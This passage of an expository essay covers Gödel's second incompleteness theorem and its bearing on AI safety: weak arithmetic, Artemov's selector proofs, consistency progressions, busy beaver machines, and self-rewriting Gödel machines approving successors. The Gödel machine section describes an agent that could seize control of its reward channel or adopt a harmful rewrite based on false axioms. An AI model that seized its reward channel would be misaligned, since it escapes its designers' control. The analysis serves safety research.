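The proof above does not apply to Q, because Q cannot verify the conditions. For decades, no one knew whether Q could prove its own consistency. Being weak does not by itself prevent a theory from proving a particular sentence, though it would be odd if a theory as weak as Q could do what Peano arithmetic can't.

In 1976 Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson settled the question by constructing a non-standard model. It satisfies the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order, including all the axioms of Q, but not induction. To make the result as strong as possible, Visser presents it for a tiny theory with two sentences, "0 = 1" (for which he uses a symbol for falsehood) and "if 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The second sentence is the only axiom, and the only rule lets us infer 0 = 1 from the two sentences together. We therefore can't prove 0 =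 1 without already having it.

The model nevertheless contains a number that codes a "proof" of 0 = 1. This proof begins with the axiom, repeated on infinitely many lines. It ends with infinitely many lines stating 0 = 1, ordered like the negative whole numbers, with a last line but no first. Each of these lines follows correctly from the axiom and an earlier line stating 0 = 1, so a line-by-line check would find no mistake. We need induction to rule this "proof" out, by showing that there must be a first line stating 0 = 1 and that this line has no justification.

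Since the laws in the model do not prove even this tiny theory consistent, they do not prove Q consistent, and Q does not prove itself consistent either. Visser's own version, whose central lemma he developed with ChatGPT, codes lists of numbers as products of two-by-two matrices. This version shows that adding every true law about polynomials would still not yield a proof of consistency. Such laws include x + y = y + x and the fact that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. Con(T) is more complicated than these laws, because checking a proof involves searching through its earlier lines.

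Kreisel had objected that the question was pointless because, in his view, a formula cannot express "Q is consistent" within a theory that is unable to prove basic facts about proofs. Bezboruah and Shepherdson conceded this and presented their result as a technical challenge. Visser thinks they conceded too much, because the formula is about the ordinary numbers and its meaning doesn't depend on which axioms we use to prove it. Similarly, a theorem keeps its meaning when mathematicians ask whether they can prove it without the axiom of choice. Visser's reply seems right to me for safety sentences in particular, because "this program never outputs the string" describes the same program whichever theory we use to try to prove it.

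In 1985 Pavel Pudlák proved, much more generally, that no consistent, effectively axiomatised theory T interprets Q + Con(T). He worked inside Q with only the well-behaved numbers, such as the numbers x for which 0 + x = x. Q proves that 0 is one of these, and that if x is one, so is Sx. In the earlier structure with the extra objects a and b, this condition excludes both. Using further conditions of this kind, Pudlák defined an initial stretch of the numbers, called a *cut*, on which a stronger theory holds. One such theory is Samuel Buss's S¹₂, which formalises fast computation and is strong enough for Gödel's argument.

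Con(T) also holds in the cut, because if no number codes a contradiction, no number in the cut does. So if T interprets Q + Con(T), it also interprets S¹₂ + Con(T), and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's argument. The second theorem thus still applies when a theory's consistency is stated in weak arithmetic.

Both results apply to Q, but they differ elsewhere. The 1976 method depends on how we code lists, and Visser sees no hope of extending it to theories with somewhat more induction, where the endless "proof" cannot exist. Pudlák's theorem does not extend to the weaker theory R, the list of particular facts from the 1953 book. If we write Con(R) suitably, R interprets R + Con(R). Some stronger theories also prove a form of their own consistency, either because they don't meet one of the conditions or because consistency is stated differently.

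### A program that is safe only if T is consistent

Suppose a program goes through all finite texts in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If it finds such a proof, it outputs the forbidden string. Otherwise it runs forever. The program is safe exactly when T is consistent, and T can prove this equivalence. So if T proved that the program is safe, it would also prove Con(T) and would therefore be inconsistent. The program would then eventually find a proof of 0 = 1 and output the forbidden string.

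If T is consistent, the program is safe, but T cannot prove that it is safe. Another theory may be able to. For example, set theory proves that the natural numbers form a set in which all the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true. It therefore proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and that the program searching Peano arithmetic for contradictions is safe.

The difficulty also lies in how the program is written, since its output is very simple. If T is consistent, the program never outputs anything, just like an empty loop, which T easily proves safe. A gate that required a proof in T would block the search program and allow the loop. This would do no harm for most purposes.

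Researchers have made such programs small. They measure size by the number of states in a Turing machine that reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape. For each state and symbol, a table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Yedidia and Aaronson presented a 7,910-state machine that set theory cannot prove runs forever. It tests Harvey Friedman's statement about graphs. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the machine relies on a result for which Friedman has not published a proof.

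The later record machines search for a contradiction in ZF, which is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. Adding that axiom does not change which machines the theory can prove run forever. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in 2016, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four more records, of 335, 254, 230 and 215 states, followed between 11 and 21 October 2026. ChatGPT helped find two of these machines. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to formalise the result in the proof checker Rocq.

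A 192-state machine halts only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a contributor to the same wiki used ChatGPT to find the machine on 16 November 2026. New Foundations interprets Peano arithmetic, so, by Pudlák's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

Mathematicians have determined whether each Turing machine with up to five states halts when started on a blank tape. A five-state machine's table has ten entries, each of which is either a halt or one of 20 other instructions, so there are 21¹⁰ such machines, or about 17 trillion. Of those that halt, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps, a number known as BB(5). The proof can be carried out in ZF, so the smallest machine whose halting ZF cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF already fails to settle some machine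 with 20 states, and Peano arithmetic some machine with 10.

If so, unprovable programs can be shorter than almost any useful program, though short programs are not typically unprovable. The known examples search for contradictions, or for counterexamples to statements that logicians chose for their strength, and a programmer writing ordinary software, such as a lift controller, is unlikely to produce one by accident. Useful programs resemble these examples most when they act on whatever T proves, because their safety can then depend on whether T proves anything false.

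### Adding trust from outside

T cannot prove Con(T), but we can add it as an axiom. The enlarged theory, T + Con(T), immediately proves that the program searching T for contradictions is safe. It also proves □φ → φ for every universal safety sentence φ, where □ still refers to proofs in T. This works because, as shown earlier, a consistent theory proves no false safety sentence, and T can carry out that argument using the general form of formalised checking, σ → □σ. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because T + Con(T) is proving things about proofs in T, a weaker theory.

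Consistency is not enough for other kinds of sentence. The theory T′, which falsely asserts that T is inconsistent, is consistent but should not be trusted about which programs halt. To trust T in general, we need a *reflection principle*, which adds □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Pakhomov and colleagues distinguish this *local* form from a stronger *uniform* form, which adds the axiom "for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)" for every formula φ(x). The difference matters when T proves every instance of a law but not the law itself. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove that, for every n, Q proves 0 + n = n. Uniform reflection for Q then gives the law that 0 + x = x for every x. Local reflection applies to one sentence at a time, so it does not allow this step.

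Adding such an axiom requires some reason to believe it, and the consistency of T is not always reason enough to add even Con(T). For example, T′ is consistent, but T′ + Con(T′) is not, because T′ already proves its own inconsistency. But if T is sound, then Con(T) and both kinds of reflection are true, so adding any of them gives a sound theory.

In practice, people often get this trust from a stronger theory they already use. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that the logic of the proof checker Lean can prove ZF consistent with only one extra assumption, that every statement is either true or false. Logicians had expected that without an axiom of choice or something similar, Lean's logic would be much weaker than ZF. Carneiro also formalised the proof. Lean's logic can therefore prove that the 215-state machine runs forever. But anyone who relies on this proof is trusting Lean's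 logic, which is stronger than ZF and cannot prove its own consistency either.

The value of a single number could be enough to prove a theory T consistent. Aaronson credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that if an n-state machine halts exactly when T is inconsistent, then Peano arithmetic together with the true value of BB(n) proves Con(T). We would run the machine for BB(n) steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would. For the same reason, Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, if T is ZF, then ZF cannot determine the value of BB(n) unless ZF is inconsistent.

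### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency, but we can add its consistency as a further axiom and repeat the process. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). If T is sound, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains. Turing studied such sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, and continued them past the finite stages. Stage ω combines every Tₙ, stage ω + 1 adds an axiom stating that stage ω is consistent, and the sequence continues from there.

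Turing proved that for every true universal safety sentence, some version of this sequence proves it by stage ω + 1. The version can differ from sentence to sentence, so the theorem doesn't show that we can prove every safe program safe by adding trust often enough.

To state that stage ω is consistent, we must specify a program that lists its axioms. Many programs produce the same list, and the consistency statements for these programs need not be equivalent. Suppose we want to prove Goldbach's conjecture. In a simplified form of Turing's trick, we write a program that checks the even numbers above two in order. As long as each one is the sum of two primes, the program lists the axioms of the next Tₙ. If it finds an exception, it lists 0 = 1 as an axiom. The resulting theory is consistent only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the conjecture follows once we add the axiom that this theory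 is consistent.

If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of stage ω, and the added axiom is true. We can know that the program lists the right axioms only if we already know that Goldbach's conjecture is true, because the trick builds the answer into the description of the theory. No single version of the sequence proves every true safety sentence by stage ω + 1. If one did, a program could list the theorems of a consistent theory that proves all of them, which is impossible.

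Turing conjectured that local reflection, continued far enough, would prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that this is false for local reflection but true for uniform reflection. His proof depends on choosing particular descriptions of the theories, and we can know that those descriptions are correct only if we know that the sentence being proved is true. Pakhomov and colleagues regard the theorem as partly a negative result because a fixed number of stages is enough for every true sentence, so the number of stages needed does not measure how strong a sentence is.

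Feferman also showed that a single sequence of choices can lead to all the truths of arithmetic. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no such sequence can be defined even in the fairly complex form "there is a set of numbers such that...". It adds that Feferman stressed how little the result shows about what we can come to know. An agent that uses a program to choose each new axiom of trust cannot follow such a sequence, because the theory it builds, if consistent, is still incomplete.

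## 1960 to 2026: theories that do prove a form of their own consistency

Turing and Feferman strengthened a theory by adding axioms of trust. Other logicians have asked whether a theory can prove its own consistency without such axioms. The second incompleteness theorem does not entirely rule this out, because it applies only to the sentence Con(T) and only to theories that can prove Löb's conditions. A theory may still prove some other sentence that seems to express its consistency, or it may be too weak for the theorem to apply.

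### Changing the formula

A crude method is to redefine "provable". Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives the example of a predicate meaning "provable in T, and not the sentence 0 = 1". If T is consistent, this predicate applies to exactly the theorems of T, and T easily proves that it does not apply to 0 = 1. But the joining condition fails, because T cannot rule out that "0 = 0" and "if 0 = 0, then 0 = 1" are both provable in the new sense, while 0 = 1 is unprovable by definition. This proof of consistency therefore gives us no reason to trust T.

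Rosser's method of comparing code numbers gives a subtler example. A *Rosser proof* of φ is a proof of φ such that no smaller number codes a proof of "not φ". In a consistent theory every proof is a Rosser proof, since no theorem has a refutation. Let k code a proof of 0 ≠ 1 in a consistent theory T. T proves that no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1. T also proves that a proof of 0 = 1 with a code larger than k is not a Rosser proof, because k codes a proof of 0 ≠ 1. So T proves that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof.

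Even Q can carry out this argument. Heck discussed it in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), a mailing-list message about Sergei Artemov's proposal for proving consistency. Heck pointed out that Q also proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories. Q can do this whenever a theory's first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

In 1960 Feferman kept the usual meaning of "proof" and changed the formula that describes the axioms. His formula takes the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) in a fixed order and counts each one as an axiom only if the list up to and including it is consistent. If PA is consistent, the formula picks out exactly the usual axioms. PA can also prove that the theory described by the formula is consistent. If every initial part of the list is consistent, the whole list is too, since a proof uses only finitely many axioms. If some initial part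 is inconsistent, the formula leaves out the first axiom that makes the list inconsistent and every axiom after it, so the axioms that remain are consistent.

The proof succeeds because the description leaves out any axiom that would introduce an inconsistency. PA cannot prove that the theory described is PA itself, because it would then prove Con(PA). A program also cannot use the description to recognise an axiom, since confirming that some axioms are consistent means ruling out infinitely many possible proofs. So an agent could not run a checker that followed Feferman's description literally. It could run the usual checker for PA, but it could not prove in PA that the consistency result applies to that checker.

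### Giving up multiplication

Starting in 1993, Dan Willard weakened the theory instead. His theories have symbols for subtraction and division in place of addition and multiplication. They can still express x · y = z, for example as the statement that dividing z by y gives exactly x, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. They therefore do not contain Q, in which multiplication is always defined.

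Each of Willard's theories has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. We can use self-reference to write such an axiom for PA too, but adding it to PA gives an inconsistent theory, by the second incompleteness theorem. Willard proved that his theories stay consistent.

Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow quickly. Starting from 2, squaring n times gives a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits, while doubling n times gives one with only about n. Gödel's argument requires T to prove that any supposed proof can be turned into a longer proof about it, and so that some number codes the longer proof. Without multiplication, T cannot always prove that a large enough number exists.

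If one of Willard's theories proves that every two numbers have a sum, it can prove its own consistency only for a restricted kind of proof, in which you can't prove a lemma and then use it. To cover ordinary proofs, the theory must also stop proving that sums always exist.

Such a theory can still be useful for safety. With Willard's method, it can prove a translation of every universal safety sentence that PA proves. Proving that programs finish is harder. A program that runs an inner loop y times in each of x passes takes at least x · y steps, and the theory cannot prove in general that this number exists. The evidence that the theory is consistent comes from Willard's proof, which needs a stronger theory, and not from the consistency axiom, which is only an assumption.

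### Consistency up to a given length

In 1979 Harvey Friedman considered a weaker statement, that no proof of a contradiction in T has length n or less. If T is consistent, it proves this for each particular n, because a proof can check every text of that length or less. But the number of texts to check grows exponentially with n. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Friedman asked whether T has proofs of these statements whose length is polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n.

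Pudlák showed that it does for a wide class of theories, including PA and ZF. T can define truth for formulas short enough to occur in such a proof, and then show that every line of the proof is true, without checking every text. The definition gets longer as n grows, so this does not give one proof for all n. Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, adds that a program can construct the proofs in polynomial time. This matters for a machine because a short proof can be hard to find.

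The proofs cannot be very short either. Friedman showed that their length is at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0. For a proof system with a convenient rule for naming examples, later work raised this bound to n/(log n)², up to a constant factor. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains why such a lower bound implies the second incompleteness theorem. Writing n in binary takes about log n symbols. If T proved Con(T), it could prove the statement for any n in about log n symbols by substituting n into a general theorem. For large n, this is shorter than the lower bound allows.

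An agent that will never read a proof longer than n could use the statement for n to rule out every contradiction it might meet. But this would not convince someone who trusts only a much weaker theory S. Pudlák and others conjecture that the shortest proofs of the statement in S are longer than any polynomial in n. If so, as *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out, any proof in S would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. A sceptic could read the whole proof and still think it worth searching for a contradiction of the same length. The conjecture must be extremely difficult to prove, because it implies P ≠ NP, the open conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

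### Artemov's selector proofs

Bounded consistency requires a separate proof for each n. Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) proposes that a program that writes these proofs, together with a proof that the program always works, should count as a proof of consistency.

Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept proofs of this type. For example, they say that PA proves complete induction, the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. No single sentence of PA states this for all properties, so textbooks give a recipe that turns any formula into a proof of the principle for that formula, and it is easy to see that the recipe always works.

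A *selector proof* of the cases F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has two parts. The *selector* is a program that takes n and outputs a proof of F(n) in T. The *verifier* is a proof in T that the selector always succeeds. To prove consistency, we let F(n) state that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. For PA, Artemov's selector works as follows:

1. Take a candidate derivation D, which is a finite list of formulas. If the input does not code a derivation, output the calculation that shows this.
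2. Find the most complex formula in D, measured by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate.
3. Write a formula that defines truth for all formulas up to this complexity. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all of arithmetic, but each level of complexity has a definition of its own.
4. Write a proof in PA that every line of D is true according to this definition. The axioms are true, and the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths.
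5. Add a proof that 0 = 1 is not true according to the definition, and conclude that D does not contain 0 = 1.

The selector can calculate in advance how long each step will take, so it always halts. The verifier is a PA proof that the selector always outputs a correct proof of the right statement.

PA therefore proves "for every x, PA proves F(x)" but not "for every x, F(x)", which is Con(PA). To derive the second statement from the first, PA would need uniform reflection for its own proofs.

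The selector needs different truth definitions for different derivations. Artemov explains in *The Provability of Consistency* (2020) that the second incompleteness theorem rules out a single definable property that PA can prove all its theorems have and 0 = 1 lacks. In *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), he calls a proof *compact* if some finite set of PA's axioms is enough for all the cases. The second incompleteness theorem also rules out compact proofs of consistency. PA can prove uniform reflection for any finite set of its axioms, so it could turn a compact selector proof into an ordinary proof that all the cases hold, which would prove Con(PA).

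### What a selector proof is worth

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that selector proofs remove a "perceived logical barrier" to self-verifying AI, and that formal systems face "no intrinsic logical barrier preventing self-verification of their actual derivations". On this view, safe AI becomes a matter of engineering, alignment and formal verification. In *Two Models of Consistency*, slides for a workshop in Bern that April, Artemov (2026) had described the benefit as no longer needing to trust infinitely many derivations, because we can check one finite certificate.

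*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) gives a way to test this claim. Suppose T is sound and a program can check whether each case F(n) holds. Then T has a selector proof of the cases exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then every case holds".

To see why, suppose T has a selector proof, so that T proves that every case has a proof. If some case were false, the program's check would detect it, and T would prove its negation too, making T inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that if T is consistent, every case holds.

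Conversely, suppose T proves "if T is consistent, then every case holds". Then we can write a selector that first checks F(n). If F(n) is true, the selector turns the check into a proof. If F(n) is false, then T must be inconsistent, so the selector searches for a proof of 0 = 1 and derives F(n) from it, since everything follows from a contradiction. T can prove that, for each n, one of these methods succeeds.

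If F(n) states that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T, the condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". T proves this trivially, so it has a selector proof of its own consistency that needs no truth definitions. Grobner describes the shorter selector for any effectively axiomatised theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. If n codes a proof of 0 = 1, the selector extends that proof to a proof of F(n). Otherwise it outputs the calculation showing that n codes no such proof.

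Heck had already used similar reasoning in 2019 to show that a weak part of PA proves "for every x, T proves F(x)" even when T is PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1, which makes T inconsistent. So a proof that T can prove each case does not show that T is consistent, even if the proof comes from a theory we trust.

Artemov agrees that the shorter selector fits the formal definition, but says it offers a "fake proof" of consistency. If n coded a contradiction, the selector would just use that contradiction to produce its proof. He therefore also requires an informal argument that shows no derivation ends in 0 = 1. Formalising that argument in PA only confirms that it uses no outside assumptions. Artemov compares his rejection of the shorter selector to the usual rejection of Rosser's formula as a statement of consistency, which also relies on what the formula means. The comparison is fair, but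 it does not settle how much the longer selector shows.

Artemov extends the longer selector to every theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, by letting T prove that the lines of D are true. Suppose T is again PA with the axiom 0 = 1, and D is the one-line proof of 0 = 1. T proves that this line is true, because it is an axiom. T also proves that 0 = 1 is not true, and therefore that 0 = 1 is not in D. That last statement is false, although the selector's proof of it is correct in T.

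The informal argument therefore convinces us only if we already believe T's axioms, and believing them already gives us a reason to think them consistent. Artemov accepts that the value of the proof depends on how much we trust T. But he maintains that we need not trust anything beyond T, whereas if we add Con(T) as an axiom, then the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on, we must trust more at each step.

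### Is this what Hilbert wanted?

Artemov presents his result as a success for Hilbert's programme. He cites Richard Zach's account of Hilbert's method, which is to define an operation that transforms any derivation into a special form, then prove that the operation always succeeds and that a derivation in that form cannot prove a contradiction. This method closely resembles a selector with a verifier.

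Artemov also argues that Hilbert was concerned only with finite derivations, which have ordinary numbers as codes. In a non-standard model of PA, "for every x" also covers non-standard elements. Artemov (2025) concludes in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that Con(PA) states more than the consistency of PA, and that Gödel's theorem therefore does not show that consistency is unprovable.

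Other logicians disagreed when Artemov first circulated the idea in 2019. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, thought that Artemov had replaced Con(PA) with a weaker collection of statements, and that similar results were well known. For example, ZF proves, for each finite set of its axioms, that the set has a model. Chow saw no new philosophical insight in Artemov's idea. In reply to Heck, Artemov said that Heck had analysed a technical notion Artemov himself considered inadequate. Heck answered that Artemov's argument was simply an informal proof that PA proves each case.

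The argument from non-standard models would also apply to every other universal sentence, so Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would state more than mathematicians mean by it. Visser's reply to Kreisel applies here too: the formula is about the ordinary numbers, whichever axioms we use to prove it. Read this way, Con(PA) states exactly that PA is consistent.

Zach's description also requires a proof that the derivation *is not* a proof of a contradiction, but the verifier proves only that PA *has a proof* of this. Artemov can reply that PA can get from the second claim to the first for any particular derivation, since for each number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". But PA cannot do this for all derivations at once. Both sides accept this, so their dispute about the word "consistency" doesn't affect what an agent can derive in PA.

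### Each case and all cases

The gap between proving each case and proving all of them also appears in ordinary mathematics. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein studied sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. To get the next term, we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on.

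Starting from 3, we get 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, we get 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the numbers go on rising for an extremely long time. This sequence does reach 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. To prove this, we replace the base at each stage with ω, an infinite number larger than every whole number. The starting number 4, which is 2², becomes ω^ω. The next number is 26, or 3² · 2 + 3 · 2 + 2, which becomes ω² · 2 + ω · 2 + 2. Each step changes the base, which leaves the ω expression the same, and then subtracts 1, which makes it smaller. Such expressions cannot keep shrinking forever, so the sequence must reach 0.

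If we limit how high the exponents are stacked, PA can prove that the expressions cannot decrease forever. Larger starting numbers need higher stacks, and PA has no single proof that covers every height. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove that all Goodstein sequences reach 0.

But Gadsby notes that PA does have a selector proof. A program can take any starting number, work out how high a stack that number needs, and write the proof for that height. PA can prove that the program always succeeds. Gadsby's condition about consistency does not apply here, because a program cannot check "the sequence reaches 0" within a limit known in advance. Gadsby also proves that no set of extra axioms would give a similar condition for all claims of this more complicated kind.

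Suppose a program takes a number as input, computes the Goodstein sequence starting from that number, and shuts down when the sequence reaches 0. For each input, PA proves that the program shuts down. PA also proves that, for every input, a PA proof of this exists. But PA cannot prove the single statement that the program shuts down on every input.

### The limit at T + Con(T)

A theory can also prove every case without having a selector proof. In 2019 Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that PA has no selector proof for the consistency of PA + Con(PA).

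Gadsby's condition explains this for any sound theory T that meets the conditions of the second incompleteness theorem. A selector proof would require T to prove "if T is consistent, then T + Con(T) is consistent". Since T + Con(T) has "T is consistent" as an axiom, it would then prove its own consistency. By the second theorem, it would be inconsistent, which is impossible if T is sound. T still proves each case separately, since it can check that any given number does not code a contradiction in T + Con(T), but it cannot prove that it will always be able to do this.

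Gadsby considers selectors that prove that other selectors produce correct proofs, and shows that anything provable this way already has an ordinary selector proof.

PA can also prove a form of consistency for some theories stronger than itself. One such theory is PA plus its *slow consistency*, which is a weaker statement than Con(PA). Slow consistency is the statement that, for every n, if a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at n, then the part of PA that uses induction up to complexity n is consistent. PA cannot prove that this function always has a value. In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, Freund and Pakhomov (2017) show that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of this enlarged theory, and their method also gives a selector proof. By contrast, Pudlák conjectures that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of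 T + Con(T).

### Approving actions and approving successors

Suppose an agent and its successor both act only on proofs in T. When the successor submits a proof that an action is safe, the agent can check the proof and then derive in T that the action is safe. It can do this for every proof that arrives, though longer proofs take more computation. The Airlock already works this way when it checks one tool call at a time. Artemov is therefore right that logic does not prevent a system from verifying its actual derivations.

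The selector for consistency adds little here. An agent that has a derivation can check whether it ends in 0 = 1 by reading the last line, which takes much less computation than running the selector. The verifier also covers derivations the agent has not yet received, but it shows only that, for each such derivation, T proves that it does not end in 0 = 1.

An agent that shuts down when its successor starts cannot check later proofs as they arrive, so it needs a guarantee beforehand that every action will be safe. Its designers could let it approve a successor whenever T has a *selector proof* that every step is safe. If T is sound, the agent will then approve only safe successors. By Gadsby's result, it will approve exactly those that T can prove safe by assuming Con(T), so the rule has the same effect as adding Con(T) as an axiom.

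With this rule, the agent can approve a successor that acts only on ordinary safety proofs in T, because those proofs are right as long as T is consistent. But if the successor also uses the new rule, its decisions depend on the consistency of T + Con(T), for which T has no selector proof. So the agent cannot, in general, approve a successor merely because it follows the same rule as the agent.

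## 2003 to 2026: machines that rewrite themselves, first on proof and then on test results

An agent that replaces itself only after a proof needs a way to find proofs and a standard for judging whether one version is better than another. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber provided both in *Gödel Machines* (2003), ten years before the research on successors began. The paper describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

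### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that share its running time. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, that interacts with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs. The machine's goal is to maximize a *utility function*, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

Besides the usual mathematics, the designers give the proof searcher axioms about four things:

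- *Hardware*: how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- *Code*: the machine's complete initial program, including the proof searcher.
- *Environment*: whatever the designers know about how the world responds to the machine's outputs, which may be only a range of possible probabilities.
- *Utility*: which inputs count as reward, and what actions and computing time cost.

The machine then repeats these steps:

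1. Run a *proof technique*, which is a program that writes a proof. It can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is currently in the machine's memory, so it cannot write an invalid step.
2. Let the technique also write a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite.
3. Check whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*. This states that running the candidate at a certain time t gives higher utility than keeping the present code, which would go on searching.
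4. If it is, and there is still enough time before t, wait until t and hand control to the candidate, which may replace all the software. Otherwise, continue the search.

The searcher tries every possible technique, giving longer ones a smaller share of the time. If some technique can find a proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a constant times f. But if each instruction is a single binary digit, the constant for a technique 100 digits long is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can also rewrite the searcher, if it can prove that a faster one is better.

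### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber proves that if the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

The proof is short. The option of keeping the present code includes everything that code might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. If waiting for that rewrite were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine should not have been able to prove it. The comparison also covers any further rewrites that the new code would make. The machine can't switch to a utility function that gives easy rewards, because it evaluates every switch with its present one.

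The theorem compares a switch with what the present searcher would go on to do, not with every possible program, so "globally optimal" suggests too much. If the machine never proves a target theorem, it keeps its first problem solver, however poor.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption. Suppose one axiom is that pulling a certain lever brings a reward, when in fact pulling it breaks the machine. The axioms can still be consistent, and the machine can validly prove that it should rewrite itself to pull the lever. The guarantee holds only if the axioms are true of the machine's hardware and environment.

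Even true axioms can describe the wrong goal. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, agents that are very good at maximising a function of their observations are likely to seize control of the channel that delivers those observations. A Gödel machine could do this after correctly proving that seizing the channel increases its utility.

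### Improvements the machine cannot prove

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Suppose the machine runs forever, spends half its time searching for a contradiction in its own axioms, and would get an enormous reward for finding one. If the axioms are consistent, it should drop the search. But a proof that dropping it is better would also prove that the search never succeeds, which is Con(T), the statement that the axioms are consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, the machine cannot find such a proof unless its axioms are inconsistent.

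A machine with a limited lifetime only has to prove that the search will find nothing in the time left. A finite computation can settle this, though the machine may not be able to finish it in time. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs, but a real machine encounters only finitely many events. The more practical limit is whether the machine can find a proof within its time and memory.

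Schmidhuber thinks these restrictions "should not worry us", because if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, humans cannot do much either. This is true of humans who also insist on proof, but engineers often adopt changes they have only tested.

### Trusting proofs that the machine has not yet found

Replacing the proof searcher raises another difficulty. *clarification of ai reflection problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new searcher that uses the same axioms but checks proofs faster. The new machine will therefore find proofs that the old one would not have had time to find, and will rewrite itself again based on them. The old machine can check any one of these later rewrites, but Löb's theorem prevents it from approving them all in advance on the grounds that its axioms prove only truths.

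The problem came up as early as 2004 in a mailing-list discussion, *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. Wei Dai replied that the machine only needs to prove that the new searcher can prove exactly the same theorems as the old one. The machine can often prove this, but the proof does not show that the new searcher is better. If the axioms support a harmful rewrite, a faster searcher might find it within the machine's lifetime when the slower one would not. The machine still needs a reason to think that acting on more of its theorems is good.

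Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, made the objection more precise. They studied an agent with a default action and an untrusted "suggester". The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. A Gödel machine is roughly an agent like this whose default is to stay unchanged. Because of the Löbian obstacle, it cannot approve another Gödel machine with the same theory merely on the ground that the other machine acts on proofs. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

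Fallenstein and Soares also found a less obvious problem with the default. The target theorem requires a rewrite to be strictly better than staying the same, but the machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, a machine that stays the same might later find a contradiction, use it to "prove" that some rewrite is good, and by luck choose the best rewrite of all. The machine cannot rule this out in general, so it has trouble proving that any action is strictly better than staying the same.

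Despite both arguments, a Gödel machine can sometimes prove that it should rewrite itself. In Schmidhuber's example, the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, but the machine's first program begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward. Each moment of delay loses a reward that no later rewrite can recover, so the machine can prove, without trusting any future proof, that it should switch. But most rewrites that would make a machine more intelligent are different, because their value depends on what the new version later discovers.

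The old machine also cannot avoid the problem by working out everything its successor will do, because it would then already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. In their abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they describe formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor, but think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

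### The Darwin Gödel Machine

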